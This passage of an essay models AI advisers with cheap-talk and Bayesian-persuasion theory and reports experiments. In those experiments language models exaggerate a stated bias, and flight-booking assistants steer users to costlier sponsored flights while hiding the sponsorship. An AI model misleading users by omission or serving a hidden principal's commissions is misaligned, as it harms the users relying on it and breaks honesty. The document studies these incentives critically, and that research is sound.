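A sophisticated user could get the same result by handing over the decision, but she would have to commit to not correcting it afterwards. Wolitzky reports that the best arrangement of this kind lets the adviser choose any action up to a cap of 1 − b. With b = 0.08, the cap is 0.92 and her loss is 0.0057. In a chat she keeps the final decision, and if she can work out ω from the adviser's report, she will want to act on it.

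### Which equilibrium to expect

For b = 0.08, all three equilibria in the table exist, and the theory does not determine which one a given user and adviser will play. Babbling is always an equilibrium, even when the adviser has no bias. If the user ignores every message, the adviser has no reason to make its messages informative, and if they are uninformative, she is right to ignore them.

Sobel and Crawford suggested concentrating on the equilibrium with the most intervals, because both sides prefer it before the state is known. Chen, Kartik and Sobel later gave another argument for the same choice, which Wolitzky describes. The adviser always wants to push the user upwards, so she has little reason to doubt it when it says that ω is as low as possible. A reasonable equilibrium should therefore not leave an adviser in state 0 wishing it could prove that the state is 0. With proof, she would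 invest 0, which is 0.08 away from the adviser's ideal. The adviser would rather have this than babbling, where she invests 0.5 (0.42 away), or two intervals, where she invests 0.17 (0.09 away). With three intervals she invests 0.007, which is 0.073 away, so only the three-interval equilibrium passes this test.

Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, gets a similar result by giving the adviser a small cost of misreporting. As the cost shrinks towards zero, the most informative equilibrium survives, while babbling survives only when no other equilibrium exists. Training that penalises false statements might give an AI adviser such a cost.

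### Longer conversations and more than one question

A chat usually has several turns, which can help even though the user has no information to contribute. Wolitzky works through an example by Krishna and Morgan with b = 0.1, where the best single message divides the states at 0.3. With several turns, the adviser first says whether ω is above 0.2. If it is, the two sides hold a lottery. With probability 5/9 the adviser then says whether ω is above 0.4, and otherwise the conversation ends.

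The lottery makes the first answer credible. An adviser in state 0.2 wants the user to invest 0.3. If it says "below", she invests 0.1 and it loses 0.04. If it says "above", there is a 5/9 chance that it can then guide her to exactly 0.3 and a 4/9 chance that she invests 0.6, which loses it 0.09. Its average loss is 0.04 either way, so it is indifferent between the two answers. In any lower state, it prefers to say "below". The user's average loss falls only slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Ordinary follow-up questions would not produce this improvement, because it depends on a lottery that neither side can rig.

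An adviser that gains from any sale can still give useful advice if there is more than one product. With a single product, it will recommend buying in every state, and the user learns nothing. Wolitzky gives an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two products and the buyer wants at most one. The value of each product to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is her value from not buying. The seller doesn't care which product she takes, so it can credibly say which is better. The expected value of the recommended product and the chance that she buys both rise from 1/2 to 2/3, so both sides gain. A shopping assistant with equal commissions could thus help a user choose between products even if its advice on whether to buy is worthless. If one product paid a higher commission, the seller would prefer to sell that one, and this equilibrium would no longer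 hold.

### Language models in the adviser's role

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models behave like the adviser in this theory. Each prompt gave a model the state to six decimal places, the bias, and the model's own goal, stated as a payoff formula or in words. It then asked for one short message to the receiver, who plays the user's part. The tests used five levels of bias and three versions of the prompt: a neutral one, one that told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one that stressed accurate and honest communication. Each model saw the same 200 states under every combination of bias level and prompt version.

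The original plan covered four models and 12,000 calls. The researchers later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and more conditions, for a total of 39,569 calls. A statistical procedure, the decoder, used other messages that the same model had sent under the same conditions to estimate the average state behind each message. No person or second model read the messages.

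The main measure is how much a message reveals about which twentieth of the range the state is in. It runs from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. The measured figures below are averages over the three prompts and exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its calls.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Informativeness in the best equilibrium | Measured informativeness |
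|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but always far more than the best equilibrium allows, about 4.5 times as much at a bias of 0.12. Telling them to maximise their payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference. People in laboratory versions of the game also reveal less as interests diverge, but often still more than the best equilibrium allows.

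The models mostly reported a single number, the state plus their bias, instead of an interval. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The models can't have followed this rule exactly at the larger biases, because informativeness would then have stayed closer to 1.

The decoder could undo a constant exaggeration, so the models gained nothing by it. But they did better than they would have by playing the equilibrium. At b = 0.08, the median loss to the model was 0.0075, against 0.0327 for an adviser in the three-interval equilibrium. The equilibrium is a best reply only to a user who expects intervals. When the decoder is already fitted to a model's habits, a precise and predictable message gives the model a smaller loss. A person who believed the number would have shifted their action by the full amount of the bias, to the adviser's ideal action.

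#### The hint and the decoder error

In another condition, the researchers told each model how many intervals the best equilibrium has. The reasoning models then often stated a correct interval: Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84–99% of messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20–64%. The other four models almost never did. The hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, so the models that could produce the equilibrium had good reason not to use it without the hint.

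A model that produces the right intervals may have recalled the formula for this textbook case, which is probably in the training data, instead of working them out. To test this, the researchers gave the models a false hint that specified two more intervals than the true maximum, a number for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the hint and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9–35% of messages. No other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 tended to send bare labels such as "Interval 9", which fit the false number, so it may have succeeded with the correct hint partly because it was following the hint.

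The first analysis of the hint condition was wrong because the decoder treated the first number in each message as a position on a single scale. That worked for the ordinary prompts, where nearly all messages were plain numbers, but with the hint it read "Interval 7" as 7 and "[0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the correct intervals in 80% of its messages, but the decoder found only two intervals and an informativeness of 0.170. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues decoded each message format separately, the same messages gave six intervals and an informativeness of 0.540, close to the equilibrium value of 0.529. The percentages for the hint come from a separate check, in which they compared the text of each message directly with the equilibrium intervals, without a fitted decoder.

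#### A bias stated in the prompt

The researchers gave the models their bias in the prompt rather than through training. A model told that its payoff is −(a − ω − b)² may simply mention the payoff or role-play having it. Nothing in the experiment rewarded the model for moving the receiver's action, and it got no feedback between messages. An adviser whose training had rewarded higher investment might never state its bias so openly, and the bias might vary from one question to the next, making it harder for the receiver to correct for. The high informativeness in the table is therefore evidence about how these models behave when told they have a conflict of interest, but weak evidence about advisers that acquired one through training.

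### Advisers that learn from the user's reactions

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies an adviser that learns its behavior from rewards. Its example is a rental platform such as Airbnb, which suggests prices to hosts and sees what they then charge. The adviser is a simple Q-learning algorithm, not a language model. It keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every pair of state and message. In each round it observes the state and usually sends the message with the highest estimate, but occasionally sends one at random. It then moves the estimate for that message towards the payoff it received. The user knows the adviser's current rule and always chooses the best action given that rule, though she can't tell when a message is random.

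When the two sides want the same thing, learning gets rid of babbling. If the adviser happens to send some message slightly more often in one state, the user's response to that message moves slightly towards that state. This raises the adviser's payoff from sending the message in that state, so the adviser sends it there even more often. In simulations with 21 states and no bias, every run that began with babbling ended with at least 98% of the benefit of full revelation, but none reached 100%. The user treats each message with a little caution because it might be random, and the adviser learns to exaggerate to compensate.

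Calvano and colleagues prove that an adviser whose bias is more than half the distance between neighbouring states never settles on any equilibrium. The interval equilibria need only a few of the available messages. The adviser still occasionally sends the others at random, and since they carry no information, the user responds to them by choosing about 0.5. In a state near 0.5 − b, the adviser wants that action, so it learns to send one of these messages on purpose, which destroys the equilibrium. Equilibria that use the spare messages by having the adviser choose at random among several with the same meaning are also unstable.

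In the simulations, at biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the adviser instead groups the highest states under one or a few messages. Below them it reveals the state almost exactly, but in a code that keeps changing, because in each state it gradually learns to send the message that previously meant a slightly higher state. The adviser stops using the lowest message, the user comes to treat that message as uninformative, and the adviser then reuses it for states near the middle. On average, both the adviser and the user do better than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium.

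More information gets through because the adviser is slow to act on its incentive to exaggerate. A single exaggerated message misleads the user because she can't distinguish it from an ordinary one. As the adviser repeats the exaggeration, she reinterprets the message and the adviser's gain disappears. By then, the adviser has begun to drift towards the next exaggeration. Equilibrium analysis rules out every precise code because the adviser would gain by deviating from it. The learning adviser does deviate, but the user can still interpret the code it is using at each stage.

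This qualifies a claim in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a survey of the links between game theory and reinforcement learning. It states that an informative protocol which is not an equilibrium "will not survive training, whatever the architecture". In Calvano and colleagues' model, no particular code survives, which is consistent with the claim. But the equilibrium codes don't survive either, and the communication stays informative throughout. The lack of a precise equilibrium therefore doesn't imply that a trained adviser will end up vague.

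How quickly the adviser should stop experimenting depends on whether it is biased. If it is unbiased, reducing its random messages very slowly nearly always leads to full revelation, but if it is biased, slowing the reduction eventually lowers its own payoff. A designer who isn't sure whether the platform's interests match the users' therefore can't pick one setting that is best in both cases.

All of these results assume that the user either knows the adviser's rule at every moment, as in the main model, or learns it quickly. Calvano and colleagues prove the second case for a user who learns so much faster than the adviser that its rule is practically constant for her. They leave open what happens if she learns more slowly than the adviser, but conjecture that the adviser would exaggerate more and more in response to behavior she had already abandoned, and that communication could become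 less informative or collapse into babbling. Earlier simulations by Condorelli and Furlan, in which both sides learn by reinforcement, still found substantial communication, so a user who is not perfectly informed may still learn something from the adviser.

It isn't obvious which case fits a chatbot. If a provider updates its model only every few months, users have time between updates to notice which way its advice is biased, but only if they find out what the right answer was. An Airbnb host sees within weeks whether the room was booked at the suggested price. The user with the savings may not know for thirty years what share she should have put into the fund, and the provider will have replaced the adviser many times by then.

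## Providers that fix the adviser's policy in advance

A cheap-talk adviser has a reason to exaggerate every time it answers, but its provider can commit to a rule for answering in advance. The provider trains a model, writes its standing instructions and releases it to answer millions of future questions. If the model then stays unchanged, the provider has chosen the rule before anyone knows the state in a particular user's case. This commitment can make a misaligned adviser's recommendations persuasive.

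### Whether deploying a model is a commitment

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models each provider as committing in advance to a conversation rule, which specifies how to continue any conversation from any point. The paper's example is deploying one version of a language model with fixed weights.

But the theory also requires that the user know the rule and be able to rely on it. Collina and colleagues assume that she knows it. A real user sees little beyond the answers to her own questions, and the provider can change the model or its instructions without telling her. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk is the better model because language models give advice after seeing the relevant input and cannot commit to a policy that an outsider has verified.

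Each view fits a different time scale. A deployed model follows a fixed policy between updates, even if its provider would now prefer a different one, but over a year of updates the provider can keep revising that policy in response to what users have come to believe.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) introduced the theory of Bayesian persuasion in *Bayesian Persuasion* and discuss when it is reasonable to assume that a sender can commit. US law obliges prosecutors to disclose evidence that favors the accused, and major medical journals consider a trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. In both cases an outsider can hold the sender to the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender gains at least as much with commitment as in any other communication game with the same preferences. Their results therefore put an upper limit on what a provider could gain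 from shaping the information, even if its power to commit is weaker.

### One yes-or-no question

Suppose a user wants to know whether a paid upgrade is worth its price to her. Her prior probability that the answer is yes is 0.3. She gets 1 if she decides correctly and 0 if she doesn't. The provider gets 1 if she says yes and 0 if she says no, whatever the truth is. (In Kamenica and Gentzkow's version, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and 30% of defendants are guilty.)

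Without advice she says no, and she is right 70% of the time. The provider gets nothing.

Now let the provider commit to a rule. Recommending yes when the answer really is yes can only help it, so the adviser always does that. When the answer is no, the adviser recommends yes with probability q. After a recommendation of yes, the user's posterior is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

She follows the recommendation if this probability is at least 1/2, which requires 0.7q ≤ 0.3, or q ≤ 3/7. The provider chooses q = 3/7. The adviser then recommends yes, and she says yes, with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

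No other rule makes her say yes more often. She says yes only when she is at least 50% sure that yes is correct, so at least half of her yes answers must be correct. The true answer is yes only 30% of the time, so she can't say yes more than 60% of the time.

| | User says yes | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0% | 70% |
| Cheap talk | 0% | 70% |
| Provider's best rule | 60% | 70% |
| Always truthful | 30% | 100% |

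Under the provider's best rule, the buyer is always right when the adviser recommends no (40% of the time) and right half the time when it recommends yes (the other 60%), so she is right 70% of the time overall. Without advice she would be wrong just as often, but her mistakes would be missing every upgrade worth having rather than buying upgrades that aren't.

She gains nothing because no message makes her strictly prefer a different action. If the adviser recommends no, she does what she would have done without advice, and if it recommends yes, she is indifferent between yes and no. The model assumes that she says yes when indifferent, but this assumption matters little because the provider could set q slightly below 3/7, and she would then slightly prefer to follow a recommendation of yes.

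The provider needs to commit to the adviser's policy in advance to get this result. When the answer is no, the adviser says so 4/7 of the time and loses a sale. Those honest answers make a recommendation of yes believable, but the adviser would never give them under cheap talk.

A user can still gain from a provider's best rule if she has other options. In the email decision, she could send version A, send version B, or think first, which lowers her payoff by 4. Suppose the provider wants her to send A. She will do so without thinking only if she is at least 11/15 sure that A is right, so the provider's best rule recommends A whenever A is right and in 4/11 of the cases where B is right. She then sends A about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if she had thought first. But her payoff rises from 1 to about 2.27, because the rule recommends B only when B is right, and she can then send B without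 thinking.

### When the user cannot see the rule

Suppose the user has learned to follow the adviser in the upgrade example, and an update then raises q from 3/7 to 0.6. If she doesn't notice, she says yes 72% of the time and is right 58% of the time, which is worse than having no adviser. If q rises to 1, she is right only 30% of the time. The provider gains from either change as long as she keeps following the adviser, so a user who expects such changes has no reason to trust the original rule.

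*Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (Zhang and Li, 2026) studies a case between full commitment and none. The provider's rule binds the adviser with probability ρ, and otherwise the adviser sends whatever message yields the highest payoff. The user knows ρ but doesn't see the rule or whether it applied.

In the upgrade example, an unbound adviser always recommends yes. If ρ is 0.8, the provider can compensate by writing a more honest rule, with q equal to 2/7. The overall chance of a false yes is then 0.8 × 2/7 + 0.2, which is still 3/7, and the user still says yes 60% of the time. The provider loses nothing as long as ρ is at least 4/7, meaning the commitment fails in at most three cases out of seven. If it fails more often, the user goes back to saying no, even if the rule is perfectly honest.

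Zhang and Li also show that the user doesn't need to see the rule. A trusted certifier can give her a sample of past recommendations with the correct answers. From this she learns how often each recommendation is right, which is all she needs to decide whether to follow it. However, the provider must have no influence over the sample, and the adviser she consults must behave like the one that made the sampled recommendations. An update to the adviser could change its behavior and make the sample unreliable.

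Without a certifier, the user might estimate the rule from her own experience. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) finds that rules designed for a user who already knows them work less well for the sender when the user has to infer them over repeated rounds. The upgrade example suggests why. At q = 3/7, exactly half of the yes recommendations are right in the long run, so a user who has seen thirty of them could easily have seen fewer than fifteen turn out right and stopped following them. To allow for her uncertainty about the rule, a provider might lower q, which would give her better advice. At q = 0.3, a yes would be right 59% of the time, and she would be right 79% of the time overall.

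### Many questions at once

A user often wants to know several things, and the provider may have an interest in all of them. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends the yes-or-no model to n questions. The adviser knows all the answers. The user gets 1 for every question she answers correctly, and the provider gets 1 for every question she answers with yes. The provider again commits to a rule that she knows.

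Let p_i be the prior probability that the answer to question i is yes. On her own she gives the likelier answer to each question, so the expected number she gets right is

R₀ = Σ max(p_i, 1 − p_i).

Several rules may tie as best for the provider, and R_max is the largest expected number she can get right under any of them. Yachbes and Tardos prove that R_max is at most 3/2 times R₀.

#### Proof of the 3/2 bound

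Write R for the expected number of right answers under some rule, S for the expected number of yes answers, and P = Σ p_i for the expected number of questions whose true answer is yes. For any single question,

(1 if she is right) + (1 if she says yes) ≤ 1 + (1 if the true answer is yes).

If she says no and the truth is yes, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2. In the other three cases the two sides are equal. Adding up the questions and taking averages gives

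R + S ≤ n + P.

The more yes answers the provider gets, the fewer answers can be right. To bound R from above, it is therefore enough to show that the provider can always get at least a certain number of yes answers.

One rule that is always available pairs the truth with a decoy. The adviser looks at the true list of answers, X, and draws a second list, Y, from the prior, independently of X. It shows the user both lists without indicating which is the true one. Since both come from the same distribution, she considers each equally likely to be true. If either list has a yes for question i, she is at least 50% sure of yes, and she says yes. This happens with probability

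1 − (1 − p_i)² = p_i + p_i(1 − p_i).

Let e_i be the smaller of p_i and 1 − p_i, which is her chance of getting question i wrong without advice. The product p_i(1 − p_i) equals e_i(1 − e_i), and this is at least e_i/2 because e_i is never more than 1/2. So the pairing rule produces at least P + E/2 yes answers, where E = Σ e_i = n − R₀ is the number of errors she would make on her own. The provider's best rule does at least as well, hence

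R_max ≤ n + P − (P + E/2) = n − E/2 = (n + R₀)/2.

The provider's best rule removes at most half of her errors. She gets at least half of the questions right on her own, so n is at most 2R₀ and R_max is at most (3/2)R₀.

#### Independent questions

If the questions are independent, the user gains nothing. As in the upgrade example, the probability that she says yes to question i can't exceed 2p_i, or 1 if p_i is above 1/2. In both cases the limit equals p_i + e_i. The provider can reach this limit on every question by applying the single-question rule to each one separately, because a recommendation on one question gives her no information about the others. S is then P + E, so by the inequality above she gets at most n − E answers right, which is R₀. With ten independent questions like the one about the upgrade, on average she says yes to six instead of none and gets seven right either way.

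When the answers are correlated, a recommendation on one question also shifts her beliefs about others. The provider may then be unable to reach the limit on every question at once, and when it has to give up some yes answers, she can get more answers right. Her gain is small if the correlation is slight. Yachbes and Tardos show that she gains at most 0.05n right answers if every possible list of answers has at least 95% of the probability it would have under independence.

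#### An example with six questions

Yachbes and Tardos also construct a case where the user can gain substantially. There are six possible lists of answers, and the prior probability of yes is 2/5 for the third question and 1/2 for each of the others, so R₀ is 3.1. The adviser's rule always narrows the truth down to two equally likely lists (1 stands for yes):

| The truth is one of | Probability | Yes answers | Right answers, on average |
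|---|---|---|---|
| 100101, 100110 | 0.2 | 4 | 5 |
| 001000, 010111 | 0.4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 100011, 111000 | 0.2 | 5 | 4 |
| 010111, 111000 | 0.2 | 6 | 3.5 |

The provider gets 5 yes answers on average, and Yachbes and Tardos prove that no rule gets more. The user gets 3.9 answers right, so the ratio of R_max to R₀ is 39/31, or about 1.26. The best possible general bound is therefore between 39/31 and 3/2.

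But the provider would also get 5 yes answers if the adviser told her nothing, because she would be undecided on five questions and, in the model, can say yes to all of them. R_max is calculated with the rule that helps her most among those the provider likes equally well. If the provider preferred silence, she would get 3.1.

### What the bounds imply for a real adviser

3/2 is an upper bound on what the user can gain, not a guarantee, despite the title of the work. The only lower bound is R₀, the no-adviser benchmark, and it holds only if she understands the provider's rule.

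The ceiling assumes a provider that wants as many yes answers as possible and has found the best rule for getting them. With an honest adviser, she would get all n questions right, which can be up to twice R₀. The ceiling also doesn't cover a provider that wants yes answers but also loses something when customers regret a purchase. Such a provider won't necessarily reveal more, because Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can reduce communication.

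The result on independent questions is perhaps the more useful warning, because it shows that an adviser can often be right about many different things without helping the user. Under the provider's best rule, the adviser gives seven right answers out of ten, but she would have done as well alone. Its accuracy has to be compared with hers, and even an adviser that is always right when it advises against buying can leave her no better off overall.

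### What providers gain from the user's decisions

The models take the provider's interest as given. In practice, that interest may come from several sources, and the user may not know about all of them. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) calls providers, advertisers and others "shadow principals" when their aims shape an AI agent that supposedly works for the user.

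#### Advertising and engagement

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for US adults on its free and cheapest plans. Revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries. Google also runs ads in its AI search answers (Southern, *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*, 2026).

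An ad beside an answer needn't bias the answer. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and are separate and labelled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a technical separation, in which one system writes the reply and another interprets the conversation to select ads. If the separation holds, the user receives an answer written without regard to advertisers and an ad from a company whose interest is obvious. The model of a provider that wants the user to say yes then fits the ad better than the answer.

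Even if the provider has no stake in which product people buy, it still earns more when they have more conversations in which it can show ads. OpenAI has also promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. These promises resemble commitments in the theory's sense, but a user who sees only her own chats would find it hard to tell if OpenAI broke one.

#### Commissions

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants for a company that earned commissions from certain airlines. The company's instructions encouraged the models to favor those airlines but didn't require it. Each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

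Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. Models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

In another test, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5, which had recommended sponsored flights comparatively rarely, left it out 98% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights themselves, so the models misled users mainly by what they chose to mention and how favorably they described it.

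These models did not follow the rule that would be best for the provider. When Wu and colleagues varied the commission between 1% and 20%, the models responded to it less consistently than to the user's wealth. Unexpectedly, telling GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest mostly made them recommend the sponsored flight more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. This is another problem for the idea that deploying a model commits the provider to a policy. A provider can fix a model and its instructions without knowing what rule for answering they produce, and it would have to run tests like these to find out.

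The experiments used simulated requests, so they don't show how many people would have bought the more expensive flight, and they give the user only a small part in the conversation. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a short request for a comparison removed the preference for sponsored products in every model, except where the sponsored product was harmful. In the original tests, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory loan 71% of the time. In the basic persuasion model, the user receives one message and can't ask for another. A provider that wanted to protect its commissions in a real chat would need a rule that also covered requests for a comparison, which is why Collina and colleagues define commitment over whole conversations.

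#### Disclosure and loyalty

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, point out that there is no standard way to disclose such conflicts of interest in AI agents, and no rule requiring disclosure. Their main example is Amazon's shopping agent. Amazon has reasons to keep shoppers in its app and could steer them towards its advertising partners, but it doesn't tell shoppers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against others.

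They also doubt that disclosure would be enough, because a user may lack the time or skill to evaluate it and may never see the options that the agent rejected. The upgrade example gives another reason for doubt, since the user knows exactly what the provider wants and how the adviser answers, and the advice still doesn't help her decide better. Disclosure keeps her from being right less than 70% of the time, but it can't raise that figure. Genasci Smith and colleagues instead propose a legal duty of loyalty, which would require providers to act in the user's best interests within the task she has delegated. If it worked, it would change the adviser's goal, and the user in the upgrade example would be right every time.

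## Competition between differently misaligned advisers

In the upgrade example, the provider's adviser gives the user nothing of value, but she could also ask a competitor's adviser. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the market as a whole, a user with access to competing advisers does about as well as she would with an adviser that fully shared her goals, even if every adviser on offer is badly misaligned.

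### The game and the market condition

Several providers commit to conversation rules at the same time. The user sees the rules and plans how to question the advisers. Nature then draws the state ω. All the advisers learn the same facts about it, and the user may know other facts. She talks to each adviser privately and can ask one to critique another's answer. Finally, she chooses an action a. Her payoff is u(a, ω) and provider i's is v_i(a, ω), so a provider's payoff doesn't depend on which adviser persuaded her.

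She makes the best use of whatever rules she sees, so the strategic contest is among the providers.

The condition is called approximate market alignment. It holds with error ε if there are weights w_i, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

|Σ w_i v_i(a, ω) + c − u(a, ω)| ≤ ε.

In other words, some weighted average of the providers' payoffs is close to hers, apart from a fixed amount that doesn't affect anyone's preferences. Nobody needs to know what the weights are.

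Collina and colleagues illustrate this with medical advisers. Suppose a doctor has to prescribe drug A or drug B, and each drug's maker sponsors an adviser. The doctor gets 1 if she prescribes the better drug for the patient and 0 otherwise. Each sponsor gets the same payoff as she does, plus a bonus of 2 if she prescribes its drug, so each would like every patient to take its drug. Because she prescribes exactly one drug, the sponsors' bonuses always average 1. Their average payoff is therefore hers plus 1, so the condition holds with equal weights and no error.

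Now let A be the better drug for 60% of patients:

| What the advisers do | Doctor prescribes A | Doctor is right | Sponsor A's payoff | Sponsor B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gives any information | 100% | 60% | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| B's adviser persuades, A's is silent | 20% | 60% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| At least one reveals the better drug | 60% | 100% | 2.2 | 1.8 |

If both advisers are silent, sponsor B gains by revealing which drug is better, and gains more by using a rule like the one for the upgrade. Under that rule, its adviser recommends B whenever B is better and for two thirds of the other patients, which leaves the doctor just willing to follow the recommendation. But sponsor A can then raise its payoff from 1.0 to 2.2 by revealing the truth. So in each of the first two rows, at least one sponsor would prefer that the doctor knew which drug is better.

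### Proof of the first theorem

Let V* be the user's payoff with a single, perfectly aligned adviser, and V her payoff in some equilibrium of the competitive game. Assume an aligned adviser could lead her to learn the best action given everything she and the advisers know.

Suppose one provider switches to the rule that an aligned adviser would use. The user can ignore the other providers, so she now gets at least V*. She also learns her best action and takes it no matter which provider she learned it from, so the switch leads to the same actions in the same states whichever provider makes it.

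In equilibrium no provider wants to make the switch. So for every i,

E_switch[v_i] ≤ E_eq[v_i],

where E_switch and E_eq are averages after the switch and in the equilibrium. Multiplying each inequality by w_i and adding them up gives

E_switch[Σ w_i v_i] ≤ E_eq[Σ w_i v_i].

The inequalities combine in this way only because E_switch is the same average for every provider. By market alignment, the weighted sum is always within ε of u − c. The left side is therefore at least V* − c − ε, and the right side is at most V − c + ε. The constant cancels, leaving

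V ≥ V* − 2ε.

With payoffs between 0 and 1, an alignment error of 0.05 can lower her payoff by at most 0.1.

The result holds in every equilibrium, whereas cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium too, in which messages convey no information. An equilibrium exists whenever advisers can reveal everything they know, because if two of them do so, neither alone can change what the decision-maker learns.

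The proof relies on the doctor seeing the rules. Sponsor B gains from honesty only if she notices that its adviser has become honest and starts to follow the adviser's recommendations. If she kept ignoring the adviser, the sponsor would have no reason to switch to honesty, and the silent market in the first row could persist.

### Providers that ignore their rivals

Asking several misaligned advisers is not enough if each provider designs its rule as though the user had nobody else to ask. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets the judge's payoff after a conviction and nothing after an acquittal, and the defence lawyer gets the reverse. The two lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so market alignment holds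 exactly.

A prosecutor who thinks the judge hears nobody else says nothing, because a judge who hears nothing will convict everybody. A defence lawyer with the same belief groups all the innocent defendants with half of the guilty ones, which makes the judge just willing to acquit the whole group. The judge hears both lawyers and gets an average payoff of 5/3, the same as from convicting everyone without hearing either. Full information would give 2.

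A prosecutor who knew what the defence was doing would not stay silent. Revealing the truth would double the prosecution's payoff from 2/3 to 4/3, and identifying only a few of the innocent defendants would raise it to nearly 5/3, because the judge would then convict the rest of the group. But the defence lawyer would then do better by revealing the truth, and by the theorem the judge gets every verdict right in any equilibrium between the two. Providers may be able to respond like this without studying their rivals. If a provider tunes its adviser on what users end up buying, the sales figures already reflect any second opinions those users got from rival advisers.

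### When all the advisers share a bias

The theorem gives no protection against a bias that all the advisers share. Suppose the user deciding on an upgrade, which has a 30% chance of being worth buying, can consult ten advisers whose providers each get 1 if she says yes and 0 if she says no. Any weighted average of their payoffs is the same, whether or not the upgrade is worth buying. Her own payoff from saying yes is 1 if it is worth buying and 0 if it isn't, so the error ε is at least 1/2. The theorem then guarantees her only V* − 1, which is 0.

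In one equilibrium, one adviser uses the rule that would be best for a single provider, and the other nine say nothing. The person they advise then says yes 60% of the time and is still right only 70% of the time. No provider can gain by switching, because no information could make her say yes more often.

Most of the proof still works here. Switching to honesty has the same result whichever provider does it, and all ten refuse because it would cut her yes answers from 60% to 30%. Adding up the refusals gives 0.3 ≤ 0.6, which is true but gives no information about her payoff. The proof fails when it replaces the providers' average payoff with hers, since honesty lowers theirs and raises hers. Adding an eleventh adviser with the same aim would not change this. There is also a good equilibrium in which two or more advisers reveal the truth and none can hide it alone, but the theory doesn't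 imply that the providers will choose it.

The doctor's guarantee disappears for the same reason if she can also prescribe no drug. The sponsors' average payoff then includes a bonus of 1 for prescribing any drug rather than none, which raises the error to 1/2. She may still learn a good deal, because each sponsor cares somewhat about the patient and would want to expose needless prescriptions of the other's drug.

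Market alignment is sufficient for good advice but not necessary. Suppose one adviser gains if the user says yes to the upgrade and another gains if she says no. The error is again 1/2, but in equilibrium she is right every time, because the rival can exploit any rule that leaves her in doubt. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) credits Li and Rong with a similar result, that full disclosure can arise when senders want opposite things.

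### A user who chooses imprecisely

The first theorem requires that she can learn exactly which action is best. If she learns it only approximately, two actions may look almost equally good, and a tiny difference in what she hears could change which one she chooses. The result of a switch to honesty could then depend on which adviser switched, and adding the inequalities would no longer prove the theorem.

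Collina and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming quantal response, a standard model of imperfect choice. If μ_a is her estimate of the payoff from action a, she chooses a with probability proportional to exp(λμ_a), so better actions are more likely but not certain. If she estimates that two actions are worth 0.6 and 0.5, she picks the better one 73% of the time with λ = 10 and more than 99% of the time with λ = 50. Small changes in her estimates produce only small changes in her behavior. The imprecision lowers her expected payoff by at most ln(n)/λ, where n is the number of actions, or about 0.07 for two actions and λ = 10.

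In every round, she must also tell the advisers honestly what she expects from each action. Her information and theirs must be substitutes, meaning roughly that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Two noisy measurements of the same quantity are usually substitutes. The condition fails if she knows one binary digit, the adviser knows another, and the right action depends on whether they match. Both honestly report a 50% chance of a match, so they agree immediately and she learns nothing from the adviser.

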